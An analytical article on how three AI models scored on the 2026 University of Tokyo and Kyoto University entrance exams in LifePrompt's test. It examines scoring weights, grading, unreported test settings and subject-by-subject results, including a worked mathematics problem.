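# Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 2026 University of Tokyo and Kyoto University entrance exams

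## The exams, the three models and how LifePrompt ran the test

In April 2026 the Tokyo company LifePrompt published the marks of three AI models on that year's entrance exams for the University of Tokyo and Kyoto University, two of Japan's top universities. On Tokyo's hardest track, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 496, while the top admitted applicant scored 453. Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* (2026), an English summary of an article in the business daily Nikkei, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing mark on every Tokyo track and at Kyoto's Faculty of Medicine.

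### Two exams for one place

Each of those totals adds up two exams that applicants sit about five weeks apart.

The first is the Common Test, a nationwide multiple-choice exam in January. The National Center for University Entrance Examinations, a public body, runs it jointly with the universities, and everyone answers the same questions on the same dates. The test is meant to judge how well applicants have learned the basics of high school, according to the center's rules for 2026 (大学入試センター, *令和８年度大学入学者選抜に係る大学入学共通テスト実施要項*, 2025). Each university decides how to use the marks. In 2026 the test fell on 17 and 18 January. About 496,000 people applied and some 464,000 sat it, according to *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026) by 旺文社 教育情報センター, the education research arm of the publisher Obunsha.

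English carries 200 marks in the Common Test, 100 for reading and 100 for a listening part with 30 minutes of answering time, according to the subject list from the association of national universities (国立大学協会, 2025). Japanese carries 110 marks for modern texts and 90 for classical Japanese and classical Chinese. A separate 100-mark paper covers computing and information, which the University of Tokyo examines nowhere else.

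The other exam is the second-stage exam, which each national university sets for itself. At Tokyo and Kyoto, most of the answers are written: proofs, derivations, translations and short essays. 国立大学協会's *国立大学の２０２６年度入学者選抜についての実施要領* (2024) sets the calendar. First-term exams start on 25 February and second-term exams on 12 March or later, and an applicant may choose one university or faculty from each term. Anyone who wins a first-term place and completes enrolment by 15 March is no longer eligible for a second-term place.

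Tokyo and Kyoto both hold these exams in the first term, so no human applicant could sit both in 2026. LifePrompt gave the models both universities' exams.

The University of Tokyo admits students to six tracks instead of to faculties. Students spend their first two years in a common college of arts and sciences before moving to a faculty, and their track determines which faculties they can easily enter. The table lists each track's number of places and the main faculties its students move to, from the university's application guidelines for 2025, 東京大学 (2024).

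| Track | Places | Leads mainly to |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities and Social Sciences I | 401 | Law |
| Humanities and Social Sciences II | 353 | Economics |
| Humanities and Social Sciences III | 469 | Letters, education |
| Natural Sciences I | 1,108 | Engineering, physical sciences, mathematics |
| Natural Sciences II | 532 | Agriculture, pharmacy, life sciences |
| Natural Sciences III | 97 | Medicine |

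An applicant applies to one track and competes only within it. The three humanities tracks share one set of papers, and the three science tracks share another. A model therefore has two totals, one for humanities and one for science, and LifePrompt can compare each with three passing lines, so a model can "pass" on six tracks at once. The passing line is the lowest total among applicants admitted to a track that year. The university publishes it for every track, along with the top admitted score, which is the highest total.

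Most of the headlines were about Natural Sciences III, which has 97 places. Its human applicants must also submit a written statement of their reasons for applying and attend an interview on a third day, which the other tracks do not have. The interview carries none of the 550 marks, so it does not affect the comparison of totals, but it means that a total above the passing line does not guarantee a place to study medicine.

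### Where the 550 marks come from

The University of Tokyo's own exam counts for four fifths of the total. According to a note in the university's statistics on the 2025 round, 東京大学's *令和７(2025)年度一般選抜（前期日程）第１段階選抜合格者成績及び第２次学力試験合格者成績* (2025), the Common Test's 1,000 marks are scaled down to 110 and the second-stage papers carry 440, for a total of 550. Press accounts of the 2026 results use the same maximum. The marks are divided by subject as follows.

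| | Humanities tracks | Science tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 120 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 120 |
| Foreign language, usually English | 120 | 120 |
| Two history or geography subjects, 60 each | 120 | – |
| Two science subjects, 60 each | – | 120 |
| Second-stage exam | 440 | 440 |
| Common Test, scaled | 110 | 110 |
| Total | 550 | 550 |

The effect of a weak subject on the total score depends on these weights. A model that loses half the marks in science-track mathematics loses 60 points, compared with 30 for half the marks in a single history paper. The science tracks have no history paper in the second stage. Press accounts mostly give subject results as score rates, the percentage of available marks won, so the table is needed to convert them into points.

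The Common Test is marked out of 1,000, but each mark adds only 0.11 of a point to the total. In the 2025 round, applicants for Natural Sciences III who passed the university's first screening, which is based on the Common Test, averaged about 901 marks, or 99 points after scaling. A model with a perfect score would have started the second stage 11 points ahead of that average. A 50-point lead over the best human therefore has to come mainly from the written papers, which is why their grading deserves so much attention.

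Kyoto, by contrast, has no single scale, because its faculties weight the subjects differently. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* reported that ChatGPT's totals were 771 for the Faculty of Law and 1,176 for the Faculty of Medicine. The Medicine total is higher because that faculty's scale is larger, so it doesn't indicate a better performance. Each total should be compared only with those of human applicants to the same faculty, not with a Tokyo total.

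### What the Tokyo papers ask for

Marks on these exams depend heavily on writing. The university states as a basic principle in its guidelines that it values the ability to connect knowledge and derive an answer over cramming facts, and it promises not to go beyond the high school curriculum.

The Japanese exam covers modern prose, classical Japanese and classical Chinese for both humanities and science applicants. Applicants write nearly all answers in their own words, and one question always requires a longer piece of connected prose. History and geography also use essay answers, sometimes based on maps or tables, to test whether applicants can relate facts to each other. In mathematics, applicants must give the correct answer and show their reasoning clearly enough for someone else to follow. The science exams require explanation as well as calculation. Only English uses machine-read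 mark sheets, for some of its answers, and it tests listening as well as reading.

Satoshi Kurihara, a Keio University professor who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo that high marks for AI are only natural, much as a calculator beats a person at sums, and that humans and AI should not compete on the same playing field. He also called for a rethink of exams that test retention and calculation. His first point is persuasive, because a model trained on a large share of the world's text does not prepare for a history paper as an 18-year-old does, and a higher total does not make it the better student. His description of exams as tests of retention and calculation fits the Common Test better than Tokyo's written papers, at least as the university describes them. ChatGPT scored 25% in world history and full marks in mathematics on the same Tokyo exam, whereas one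 would expect the models to do best in history if their marks came from retention alone.

### The three models

Google released Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 18 November 2025. Google uses the label "Preview" for a model that is available to users but not yet declared final. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking on 11 December. All three models can read images as well as text and can reason step by step before answering.

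By the time of the exam, two of the three models were no longer their companies' latest, although Asia Business Daily described each as its company's most advanced. According to its release, 東進 (2026), the cram school brand Toshin ran its own AI test on the same Tokyo papers with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from February 2026, and still used GPT-5.2 for OpenAI. LifePrompt therefore compared OpenAI's current model with the previous versions from Google and Anthropic. This is a fair test of the three named models, but it tends to favour OpenAI as a ranking of the companies in late February 2026.

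LifePrompt probably used the older versions because of the Common Test. LifePrompt and Nikkei had already run that exam in January with models including GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro, according to GMT8 Press' *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026). Adding one version's January mark to its successor's February mark would have combined two different models' results in one total.

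The early release dates also have an advantage. All three models were released more than two months before the second-stage exam, which was written in secret and used only once, so their original training data cannot have contained the questions. With many other AI benchmarks, a model may have seen the answers in training.

### LifePrompt and its earlier rounds

LifePrompt helps companies use AI. Its founder, Satoshi Endo, graduated in engineering from the University of Tokyo in 2021 and started the company in 2023. In *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力* (遠藤, 2025), a talk to the Tokyo metropolitan government's education council, he described the exam tests as a way to measure AI with a yardstick that most Japanese people know. On the same slide, he concluded that anyone can now hire a University of Tokyo-level brain cheaply. LifePrompt sells roughly that, so it has an interest in AI doing well, but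 it has no obvious reason to care which of the three American models comes first.

LifePrompt ran the 2026 test jointly with Nikkei and Kawaijuku, one of Japan's largest cram school chains. Nikkei reported the results, and Kawaijuku teachers graded the written answers. Cram schools like Kawaijuku prepare applicants for these exams, so their teachers know what a good answer looks like.

Endo's slides list five earlier rounds, none of them on Kyoto's exam: the Common Test in July 2023, January 2024 and January 2025, and Tokyo's own exam in March 2024 and March 2025. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4 fell short of Tokyo's minimum passing score, and did so on every track, according to Japan Forward's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exams* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored above the passing line for the first time, according to Kyodo. Common Test scores rose from 66% in 2024 to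 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026, according to Kyodo figures cited in IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026).

Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026), a story from the newspaper Yomiuri, conflicts with Kyodo's report of a pass in 2025. It quotes a LifePrompt official as saying that ChatGPT was not even within passing range "last year". But the official also says it took "only two years" to reach the top score, which points to 2024 as the year of the failure. Kyodo names the model and the result for each year, and its version is more believable. Despite the 2025 pass, ChatGPT scored only 38 out of 120 in science mathematics that year, according to the Yomiuri story.

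### From exam paper to mark

The procedure had four steps. LifePrompt first turned the exam questions into images, which Japan Forward reports it did by scanning them, and gave the images to the models. This is a stricter test than typing the questions in, because a model has to read everything on the page correctly before it can start on the problem. A Tokyo exam paper contains vertical Japanese text, classical Chinese with reading marks, circuit diagrams, graphs and chemical structures. A model may therefore lose marks because it misreads the question as well as because it reasons poorly.

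The models then answered questions in 11 subjects at each university, according to Nikkei's article as relayed by Asia Business Daily. The reports on Tokyo name eight papers: Japanese, English, world history, Japanese history, physics, chemistry, and the separate mathematics papers for humanities and science. For Kyoto they name only the two mathematics papers and chemistry. The unnamed subjects may include geography and biology, and Japanese may be counted twice, since both universities set different Japanese questions for humanities and science applicants.

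The number 11 makes it unclear which subjects counted toward the totals, and the reports do not name the pairs used. A human applicant on a humanities track answers two subjects from world history, Japanese history and geography, and a science applicant answers two sciences. If a model answered three subjects in a group, someone had to decide which two would count. That decision could change ChatGPT's humanities total, because it scored 25% in world history and replacing that paper with one at 75% would add 30 points.

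In the third step, Kawaijuku teachers graded the answers. Yomiuri says they evaluated the written part, which makes sense because the mark-sheet questions in English have fixed answers. The teachers seem to have applied the normal rules, since some answers lost marks for exceeding the length limit. Some of the teachers had also graded LifePrompt's test the year before, so they could compare the two sets, and they found the written arguments much better this time.

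The university's examiners graded the human applicants by their own standards, which Kawaijuku's outside teachers tried to reproduce when they graded the models. The highest human totals among admitted applicants were 434 in humanities and 453 in science. If Kawaijuku was more generous by 5% of the second-stage marks, that would be worth 22 points, enough to erase ChatGPT's 18-point lead in humanities but not a 50-point lead over the best human in science. Comparisons among the three models are much less affected, because Kawaijuku graded all of them.

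Finally, LifePrompt scaled each model's Common Test mark and added it to the second-stage mark. Kyodo describes this step only for ChatGPT, but the other two models must have gone through it too, since Gemini has a published total out of 550 and placing Claude above the passing lines required a total.

This unevenness appears throughout the coverage. Kyodo, Yomiuri and Japan Forward gave ChatGPT's marks and left out Gemini and Claude. Several reports include ChatGPT's scores of 503 and 452, but all of them trace back to LifePrompt. Asia Business Daily, citing Nikkei, gives only a few subject marks for Gemini and Claude and one total, Gemini's 496.

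### Settings missing from the published accounts

The reports by Kyodo, Yomiuri, Japan Forward and Asia Business Daily omit several details that anyone who wanted to repeat the test would need.

The prompt is one of them, and it matters most for the written subjects, where an answer can lose marks for its form. Tokyo sets many of its length limits in history by the number of lines on the answer sheet. If a model receives only the question page, it may have no way to tell how many characters fit on a line unless the prompt supplies the number. An overlong answer could then mean either that the model miscounted or that the prompt left out the line length.

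The reasoning setting is also missing from the record, which matters more for Claude than for the other two models. ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, as its name indicates, reasons before it answers. Users can run Claude Opus 4.5 with or without an extended reasoning phase, so its marks could come from either mode, and the difference between the two can be large on hard mathematics and physics.

The reports also don't mention whether the models could search the web during the second-stage test. Japanese cram schools compete to publish worked solutions to the Tokyo exam within hours, so a model with a search tool, running in March, might have found them. The uneven marks are some evidence against this, since a model with access to Kawaijuku's or Toshin's solutions should not score 25% in world history, but they don't rule it out for other subjects.

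LifePrompt also does not report how many times it ran each paper. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and one mistake in a long proof can lose a large share of the marks. The marks therefore depend partly on luck if LifePrompt ran each paper once, and the totals are too high if it ran each several times and kept the best. This may be the most important omission when comparing scores as close as Gemini's 496 and ChatGPT's 503.

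It is unclear whether the teachers knew which model had written each answer. They later commented on particular models, such as by praising the reasoning in OpenAI's mathematics answers, so someone had matched answers to models by then, possibly only after the grading. Knowing the model would probably have little effect on mathematics grades. A teacher's expectations of the model could affect grades more in Japanese or history, where the teacher has to judge how coherent an argument is.

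Tokyo's English exam includes a listening part, which can't be tested from scanned pages alone. LifePrompt may have supplied the recording, supplied a transcript or left the part out, and the choice slightly changes what ChatGPT's score of about 90% in English means. A transcript would turn the listening test into a much easier reading test. Some questions also ask applicants to draw a graph or figure. The reports do not explain whether the models produced drawings, described them in words for the teachers to judge, or lost the marks.

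## Mathematics, physics and chemistry

The models did best in mathematics. ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking got full marks on all four mathematics papers (humanities and science at each university) and in Kyoto chemistry. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got full marks on three of the mathematics papers, and Claude Opus 4.5 got full marks in Tokyo physics. These results come from a Nikkei article, as relayed by Asia Business Daily. An empty cell in the table means the reports give no mark.

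| Paper | ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, humanities mathematics | Full marks | Full on 3 of the 4 mathematics papers | |
| Tokyo, science mathematics | Full marks | Full on 3 of the 4 mathematics papers | |
| Kyoto, humanities mathematics | Full marks | Full on 3 of the 4 mathematics papers | |
| Kyoto, science mathematics | Full marks | Full on 3 of the 4 mathematics papers | |
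| Tokyo physics | Above 90% | | Full marks |
| Tokyo chemistry | Above 90% | | |
| Kyoto physics | | | |
| Kyoto chemistry | Full marks | | |

### Gemini's fourth paper and Claude's mathematics

Asia Business Daily doesn't name the mathematics paper on which Gemini lost marks. It mentions the three perfect scores in a sentence about the University of Tokyo, but Tokyo has only two mathematics papers, so at least one of the three must be from Kyoto.

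Tokyo's science paper is perhaps the most likely of the four. According to Toshin, it was harder in 2026 than in earlier years, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next version, got full marks on the humanities paper in Toshin's test. This evidence is weak because it comes from a different version of Gemini and doesn't cover Kyoto's papers.

If the paper was the Tokyo science one, Gemini can't have done badly on it. Gemini scored at least 66 out of 120 in mathematics, because its science total of 496 was 54 points below the maximum. Its mathematics score was probably a good deal higher, since it is unlikely to have had full marks in the Common Test, Japanese, English and the two sciences.

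The article does not give Claude's mathematics marks. Claude probably lost marks on all four mathematics papers, because the article lists where each of the three models got full marks and lists only physics for Claude. Its pass on Natural Sciences III does not show how many marks it lost, because a model with full marks in everything else could score zero in mathematics and still reach 430. The passing line was about 369 in the 2025 round, according to the University of Tokyo (2025).

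### Physics and chemistry

In its English text, Asia Business Daily reports that Claude earned a perfect score "in the Department of Physics at the University of Tokyo". This is almost certainly a mistranslation that should refer to the physics exam, since no department has its own entrance exam.

Claude's lead over ChatGPT in that paper was less than six points on a scale of 550. ChatGPT scored above 90% in physics, which is not among its five full marks, so it had more than 54 of the 60 points but not all of them. Physics is still the only science paper in the reports on which either Gemini or Claude scored higher than ChatGPT.

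ChatGPT's chemistry marks at Tokyo were also above 90% but short of the maximum. If physics and chemistry were the two sciences counted toward its total, they accounted for fewer than 12 of the 47 points it lost overall.

The reports give no physics or chemistry mark for Gemini and no chemistry mark for Claude. These missing marks do not imply low scores. According to Nikkei, as reported by Asia Business Daily, all three models performed at the level of the University of Tokyo's top candidates, and any of them could have entered medical school.

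ChatGPT had no access to internet search during the test, according to The Asia Business Daily's broadcast transcript *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exam After Failing Two Years Ago*, so it could not have looked up the cram schools' solutions. The transcript mentions this restriction only for ChatGPT, but LifePrompt presumably applied it to Gemini and Claude too, since letting only two of the three models search would have made the comparison unfair.

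### How a written answer earns marks

Graders of the Tokyo mathematics exam read the argument as well as the result, as do graders at other national universities. Kanazawa University, for example, published answers to its 2025 mathematics exam with a note that its graders also gave weight to the process and logic of each answer. The Kanazawa key gives results for questions that ask for a volume or a formula, and allows other ways of writing them, but for proofs it gives only a suggested approach, such as mathematical induction. A proof has no final number to check, so all of its marks depend on the argument.

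This also lets graders give partial credit. They can divide a problem into stages and give marks for each stage the applicant completes, even if the final answer is wrong or missing. Toshin's staff graded their AI test this way, with a scheme they wrote on the day of the exam. The reports on LifePrompt's test don't include Kawaijuku's grading scheme.

A problem from Tokyo's 2011 exam is short enough to follow from start to finish. It is far easier than a typical problem on the science paper, and the worked solution, *2011 東大数学 解答* (2011), calls it very easy. But applicants have to write out their solution just as they would for a harder problem.

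The problem concerns the function f(x) = ax³ + bx² + cx + d, which must meet three conditions:

- f(1) = 1
- f(−1) = −1
- the integral of bx² + cx + d from −1 to 1 equals 1

Many functions of this form meet all three. The applicant must find the one that minimizes I, the integral of (f″(x))² from −1 to 1/2, and give the minimum value. Here f″ is the second derivative of f, so I roughly measures how much the curve bends over that interval.

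The solution has four steps.

1. The first two conditions give a + c = 1 and b + d = 0. In the third, the cx term cancels out between −1 and 1, which leaves 2b/3 + 2d = 1. It follows that b = −3/4, d = 3/4 and c = 1 − a, so a is the only number still free.
2. The second derivative is f″(x) = 6ax − 3/2. Squaring and integrating it gives I = (27/2)a² + (27/4)a + 27/8.
3. Completing the square turns this into I = (27/2)(a + 1/4)² + 81/32. A square is never negative, so I is smallest when a = −1/4, and then c = 5/4.
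4. The answer is f(x) = −(1/4)x³ − (3/4)x² + (5/4)x + 3/4, with I = 81/32.

Tokyo's science paper usually has six problems, so each is worth about 20 marks. As an unofficial illustration, a grader might split this problem into six marks for each of the first three steps and two for the final answer. An applicant who got stuck after the first step would keep six marks, while one who wrote only the correct last line would get very few, having not shown that every other choice of a gives a larger I.

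If an applicant makes a sign error in step 2 and writes −(27/4)a, completing the square gives a = 1/4 and therefore the wrong function, but the minimum still comes out as the correct 81/32. The wrong function also meets all three conditions, so substituting it back into them doesn't reveal the mistake. Its true value of I is 189/32, more than double the minimum. Someone who checked only the stated minimum would see nothing wrong, whereas a grader who reads each line will find the slip, take off a few marks and still give credit for the method.

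An applicant can also lose marks when everything they write is correct. In step 3, an applicant could differentiate I with respect to a, set the result to zero and get the correct value, a = −1/4. But a derivative of zero can also indicate a maximum, so the applicant has to add that the coefficient of a² is positive. A strict grader will deduct marks if that line is missing.

### From 38 to 120

According to Asia News Network, OpenAI's model scored 38 out of 120 on Tokyo's science mathematics paper in 2025, and ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking scored 120 in 2026. A score of 38 is worth about two of the six problems. Asia Business Daily reports that the 2025 model got fewer than half of the questions right and attributes this to errors in its written explanations and too little elaboration.

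The teachers who graded in both years praised ChatGPT's reasoning on the 2026 science mathematics paper as extremely sophisticated. They found its answers far closer than in 2025 to the model answers that teachers write. The reports include no such remarks about Gemini's or Claude's mathematics.

The marks don't show how much of the 82-point rise comes from better mathematics and how much from better writing. A model that reached the right results in 2025 but skipped the justification would have lost many of the same points as a model that couldn't solve the problems. The score of 38 therefore probably understates what the older model could work out.

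Toshin considered the science paper harder in 2026, so an easier paper is not a good explanation for the rise. The arrival of step-by-step reasoning is not a good explanation either, because the 2025 model, o1, was already a reasoning model. The Asia Business Daily attributes ChatGPT's progress since 2024 to more computing power and much more data. These may well be part of the explanation, but the broadcast offers no evidence, and the teachers' comments are about how the model presents an argument.

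ChatGPT outscored human applicants in science only because its mathematics score rose from 38 to 120. Had it stayed at 38, ChatGPT's total would have been 421, below the top admitted score of 453.

No comparable earlier marks for Google's or Anthropic's models are public. Endo's slides give no marks for LifePrompt's earlier rounds, and press accounts of those rounds discuss OpenAI's models. Toshin ran a preliminary test in 2025, and the result was part of the reason it dropped the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, from its 2026 test. Its release gives no 2025 marks for Google's or Anthropic's models.

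The closest thing to an earlier result for Google is the January 2026 Common Test, on which its model averaged 91.4 and OpenAI's averaged 96.9, according to GMT8 Press. It doesn't show whether Gemini improved, because the same generation of Gemini took both exams and the Common Test gives no credit for an argument. One year of marks isn't enough to tell whether Gemini and Claude improved as fast as OpenAI's models did or were already good at Tokyo mathematics a year earlier.

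### Why full marks hide differences

Two models that both get full marks on a paper may still differ greatly in ability. One may have solved the hardest problem easily and the other only barely, but both receive 120, and the paper has no harder problems to separate them, which testers call a ceiling effect.

ChatGPT's four full marks against Gemini's three are a weak basis for ranking them, because they differ on a single paper by an unknown number of marks. Gemini could have failed to solve an entire problem, or it could have left out one line of the kind that loses an applicant a mark in the 2011 problem. If LifePrompt ran each paper only once, a second run might have reversed the result. In Toshin's test, all three models got full marks in humanities mathematics, so that paper contributed nothing to the ranking.

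ChatGPT's mathematics score has risen by 82 points since 2025 to 120, the highest mark available, so its true improvement may be larger. If next year's model also scores 120, the scores will not show whether it is better at mathematics.

Whether an exam is too easy to distinguish between AI models depends on which models take it. In November 2026 a reporter for The Korea Times gave AI models the English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 46 mathematics questions correctly, while the free version of ChatGPT answered 32 correctly. The models' settings and tools differed, so this was not a controlled ranking. The exam was still hard enough to separate a free model from a paid one, but it couldn't have separated Claude from another model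 that also answered all 46 correctly.

Ranking the strongest models takes harder problems, so that a better model can still solve more of them. One such test is First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in its second batch, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

In LifePrompt's test, mathematics scores were at or near the maximum, so ChatGPT and Gemini differed mainly in the other subjects. If Gemini lost its marks on a paper other than Tokyo science mathematics, the two models tied in Tokyo science mathematics, and the whole seven-point gap between their science totals came from other subjects.

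## World history, Japanese history, Japanese and English

In Tokyo world history, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 80% and ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking scored 25%, by far the largest gap between two of the models on any exam paper in the published results. Asia Business Daily, relaying Nikkei, reports both scores and says Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest in Japanese history. Kyodo News reports ChatGPT's score in English. The table converts the percentage scores into marks on the humanities tracks, and an empty cell means the reports give no result.

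| Tokyo paper | Marks available | ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World history | 60 | 25% (15 marks) | 80% (48 marks) | |
| Japanese history | 60 | | 70% (42 marks) | Highest of the three, no figure |
| English | 120 | About 90% (108 marks) | | |
| Japanese | 120 | Weak, no figure | | |

The gap in world history is 33 marks, nearly twice the 18 points by which ChatGPT's humanities total beat the best human applicant's. It probably explains why Gemini's humanities total was higher than ChatGPT's. It does not affect the science totals, which include no history paper.

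Claude must have scored above Gemini's 42 in Japanese history, so it led Gemini by at most 18 marks and possibly by only one or two. ChatGPT's mark on that paper is unknown, although Asia Business Daily reports that it struggled with Tokyo's history subjects in general. The reports give no geography mark for any model and no Kyoto marks in Japanese, English or history.

### What a world history essay has to do

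Tokyo's world history paper usually has a long essay, a set of essays of a few lines each, and about ten questions that need only a name or short phrase. The university doesn't publish how it divides the 60 marks among these three parts.

The long essay question gives a topic, a line limit and a list of terms. Applicants must use every term at least once and underline it. Each line on the answer sheet holds 30 characters, and in many years the limit has been about 20 lines, or 600 characters, roughly 250 words of English.

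One earlier paper opened with part of a speech that U Thant, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, gave in 1964 at the launch of the UN's conference on trade and development. According to the University of Tokyo's notes on that paper, applicants had to describe what the political emancipation of peoples, which U Thant had spoken of, meant in practice, by showing concretely how troubled the path of newly independent countries in Asia and Africa was in the 1960s. The university gave four terms, which it described as a guide to the answer. In a further question, applicants had to explain how the economic divide between the rich North and the poor South had come about and what people had tried to do about it.

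The examiners chose the listed terms because one argument connects them all. To answer the question, an applicant has to find that argument, not just define each term.

Suppose one of the terms was "Congo" (the example and both answers here are invented). A weak answer might read: "The Congo became independent in 1960. Katanga seceded. The Congo Crisis took place." A better answer would say that the Congo became independent from Belgium in 1960, but the mining province of Katanga broke away within two weeks with Belgian support, and the United States and the Soviet Union then backed rival sides, so independence on paper did not give the Congolese control of their own country. Both answers contain much the same facts, but only the second connects them to what U Thant said.

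A grader would check that the applicant has used each term correctly, that the events belong to the period in the question, and that each event supports the argument. A sentence about the partition of India in 1947 would be accurate but would probably earn no points, because the question is about the 1960s, and it would use up at least a line. The length limit matters so much because an applicant who knows a great deal about decolonization has to leave out nearly all of it and include only what answers the question.

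The shorter essays can demand the same thing on a smaller scale. On the U Thant paper they were about books, and knowing a book's title and date would not have been enough for any of them. Applicants had to explain how a book's slow formation, or its changes as later generations passed it on, reflected the history of a religion or a people. Another question was about books as a tool of social control.

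### ChatGPT's 15 marks

According to Asia Business Daily, the graders said ChatGPT's world history answers had "knowledge but weak logical connections". The article also reports that some answers lost marks for exceeding the length limit. It mentions these deductions directly after the world history mark but doesn't specify the subject, so some may have been in Japanese history or Japanese.

The first part of the verdict is easy to believe. IntelliNews reports that ChatGPT averaged 97% over 15 subjects in January's Common Test, and Library Learning Space (2026) reports that its lowest score was 90%, in Japanese. The 15 subjects very probably included world history, in which case the same model scored at least 90% on one world history exam and 25% on another about five weeks later. The Common Test is multiple-choice, so it tests the knowledge that the graders found in ChatGPT's essays but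 doesn't require a connected argument.

But weak connections alone don't seem enough to bring a mark down to 25%. If the short factual questions carry ten marks and ChatGPT got them all, which is likely given its Common Test results, it earned only five of the 50 marks for essays. Teachers who grade practice essays usually give some credit for each relevant fact, so an essay with the right facts in a poor order should earn more than a tenth of the marks. Kawaijuku's unpublished grading scheme might have been harsher.

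Overlong answers could account for the rest. Graders of Japanese exams may take a few marks off an answer that exceeds the limit, or give it none. But a single overlong essay can't explain the result. If the long essay was worth 20 marks and ChatGPT got zero for it, full marks on everything else would still have given it 40 marks, or 67%.

Several overlong answers could explain the lost marks, and they would be likely if LifePrompt's prompt didn't give the length of a line. A model that wrongly assumed 40 characters to a line would exceed the limit in every essay where it tried to use all the space, and so lose marks throughout the paper.

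This explanation doesn't easily account for Gemini's 48 marks, since Gemini presumably worked from the same images and prompt. It may have written shorter answers, or it may have used the 30-character line, which is common knowledge among applicants and appears on many Japanese websites about the exam. Either would be a real difference between the two models, but a much less interesting one than a difference in the ability to build a historical argument. LifePrompt could remove it by adding a sentence to the prompt.

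A strict grader is a less likely cause. If one teacher graded both models' answers, strictness would have lowered both marks. If two teachers shared the work, the one who graded ChatGPT would have had to give less than a third of the marks a colleague would have given the same answers. Teachers seldom disagree about essays by that much, and Kawaijuku's staff have plenty of practice applying a common standard because it runs mock exams for University of Tokyo applicants.

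The sources also differ on what the 25% measures. Asia Business Daily gives it as the score for the whole subject. Kyodo News reports that ChatGPT scored "only 25 percent on essay-style questions in subjects like World History", which would leave out the short factual questions and might include essays from another subject. Under the same invented split of ten marks for short answers and 50 for essays, full marks on the short answers and 25% on the essays would give ChatGPT about 22 marks out of 60. Gemini's lead would then shrink from 33 marks to about 26.

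Asia Business Daily's figure is probably more reliable. It comes from Nikkei, LifePrompt's partner in the test, and appears beside Gemini's score rate for the same exam paper. Kyodo's version fits the graders' comment better, though, because in it ChatGPT still earned some marks for what it knew.

### One model's essays and "AI" essays

Kyodo's story calls ChatGPT "the AI" when reporting the 25%. Asia Business Daily writes that "AI, in particular, excelled in science and engineering subjects" before reporting OpenAI's weaker results in the humanities. A hasty reader could easily conclude that AI is able to calculate but not to write a history essay.

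Gemini's mark contradicts this. It scored 80% on the same world history paper, answering in Japanese. The highest-scoring admitted humanities applicant got 79% (434 of 550 points) over the whole exam. Tokyo doesn't publish applicants' marks by paper, so their world history marks can't be compared directly with Gemini's, but 80% is very unlikely to be a weak mark by human standards.

Gemini too did worse in history than in mathematics, with 70% to 80% in history and full marks on three of the four mathematics papers. Claude's results don't show whether this is a general pattern, because neither its mathematics marks nor its exact history marks are public. A mark of 80% may also be close to the practical maximum for a Tokyo history essay, because graders can always find another link that the applicant left out, while a correct and complete proof gets full marks.

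### Japanese history at Tokyo and Kyoto

Tokyo's Japanese history paper also consists of short essays, but a typical question supplies several brief passages about a period, often drawn from historical documents, and asks for an explanation of a few lines that uses them. Much of the difficulty is in seeing what the passages have in common. An applicant who ignores them and repeats what a textbook says about the period will usually fail to answer the question.

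Claude did best on this paper, and Gemini scored 70%, ten percentage points below its result in world history. The press reports include graders' comments only on ChatGPT's history answers, so it is unclear whether Claude used the passages better, knew more, or kept to the length limits.

Kyoto's papers could have helped to separate these possibilities, because they have far more short-answer questions. Kyoto University has published model answers for its 2026 Japanese history paper. In the first three of its four questions, applicants mostly supply names, dates and phrases, such as the scholar Arai Hakuseki, the year 1946, or a definition of tenant farming as renting land from a landlord and paying for its use. The fourth question has two parts, one on how government worked when regents ruled in the emperor's name and one on new economic developments in the Kamakura period, which began in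 the late twelfth century. The university gives no model answer for either part, only its aim of testing whether applicants accurately understand the basics.

World history at Kyoto leans in a similar direction. In a cram school's reprint, the second question on the 2026 paper has two passages with 29 underlined points, each with one or more questions. One passage follows the armies of western Asia from the Mongol invasions onward. The cram school notes that some questions required applicants to interpret a source or reason from the passage, as in 2025, so this tests more than recall, though it is still very different from a 600-character essay.

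ChatGPT's missing Kyoto history mark would therefore be more informative than most of the other missing marks. If it scored 90% at Kyoto, compared with 25% at Tokyo, that would suggest that long essays, or their length limits, caused the low Tokyo score. A low score at Kyoto would suggest a problem with history itself, which would be surprising given its Common Test result.

Even short answers can be hard to grade. Kyoto expected applicants to name the Public Order and Police Law as the law that restricted attendance at political meetings at the time of a 1924 declaration. It later found that some textbooks mention a 1922 amendment that had already allowed adult women to attend such meetings, and concluded that the question had no correct answer. A well-informed model might have rejected the expected answer because of that amendment. If LifePrompt counted this paper, Kawaijuku's teachers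 had to decide how to handle the question, but the reports don't mention what they did.

### English and Japanese

ChatGPT scored about 90% in Tokyo English, or about 108 of 120 marks. Japan Forward also gives the 90% figure. ChatGPT lost about 12 marks in English and 45 in world history, even though English is worth twice as much.

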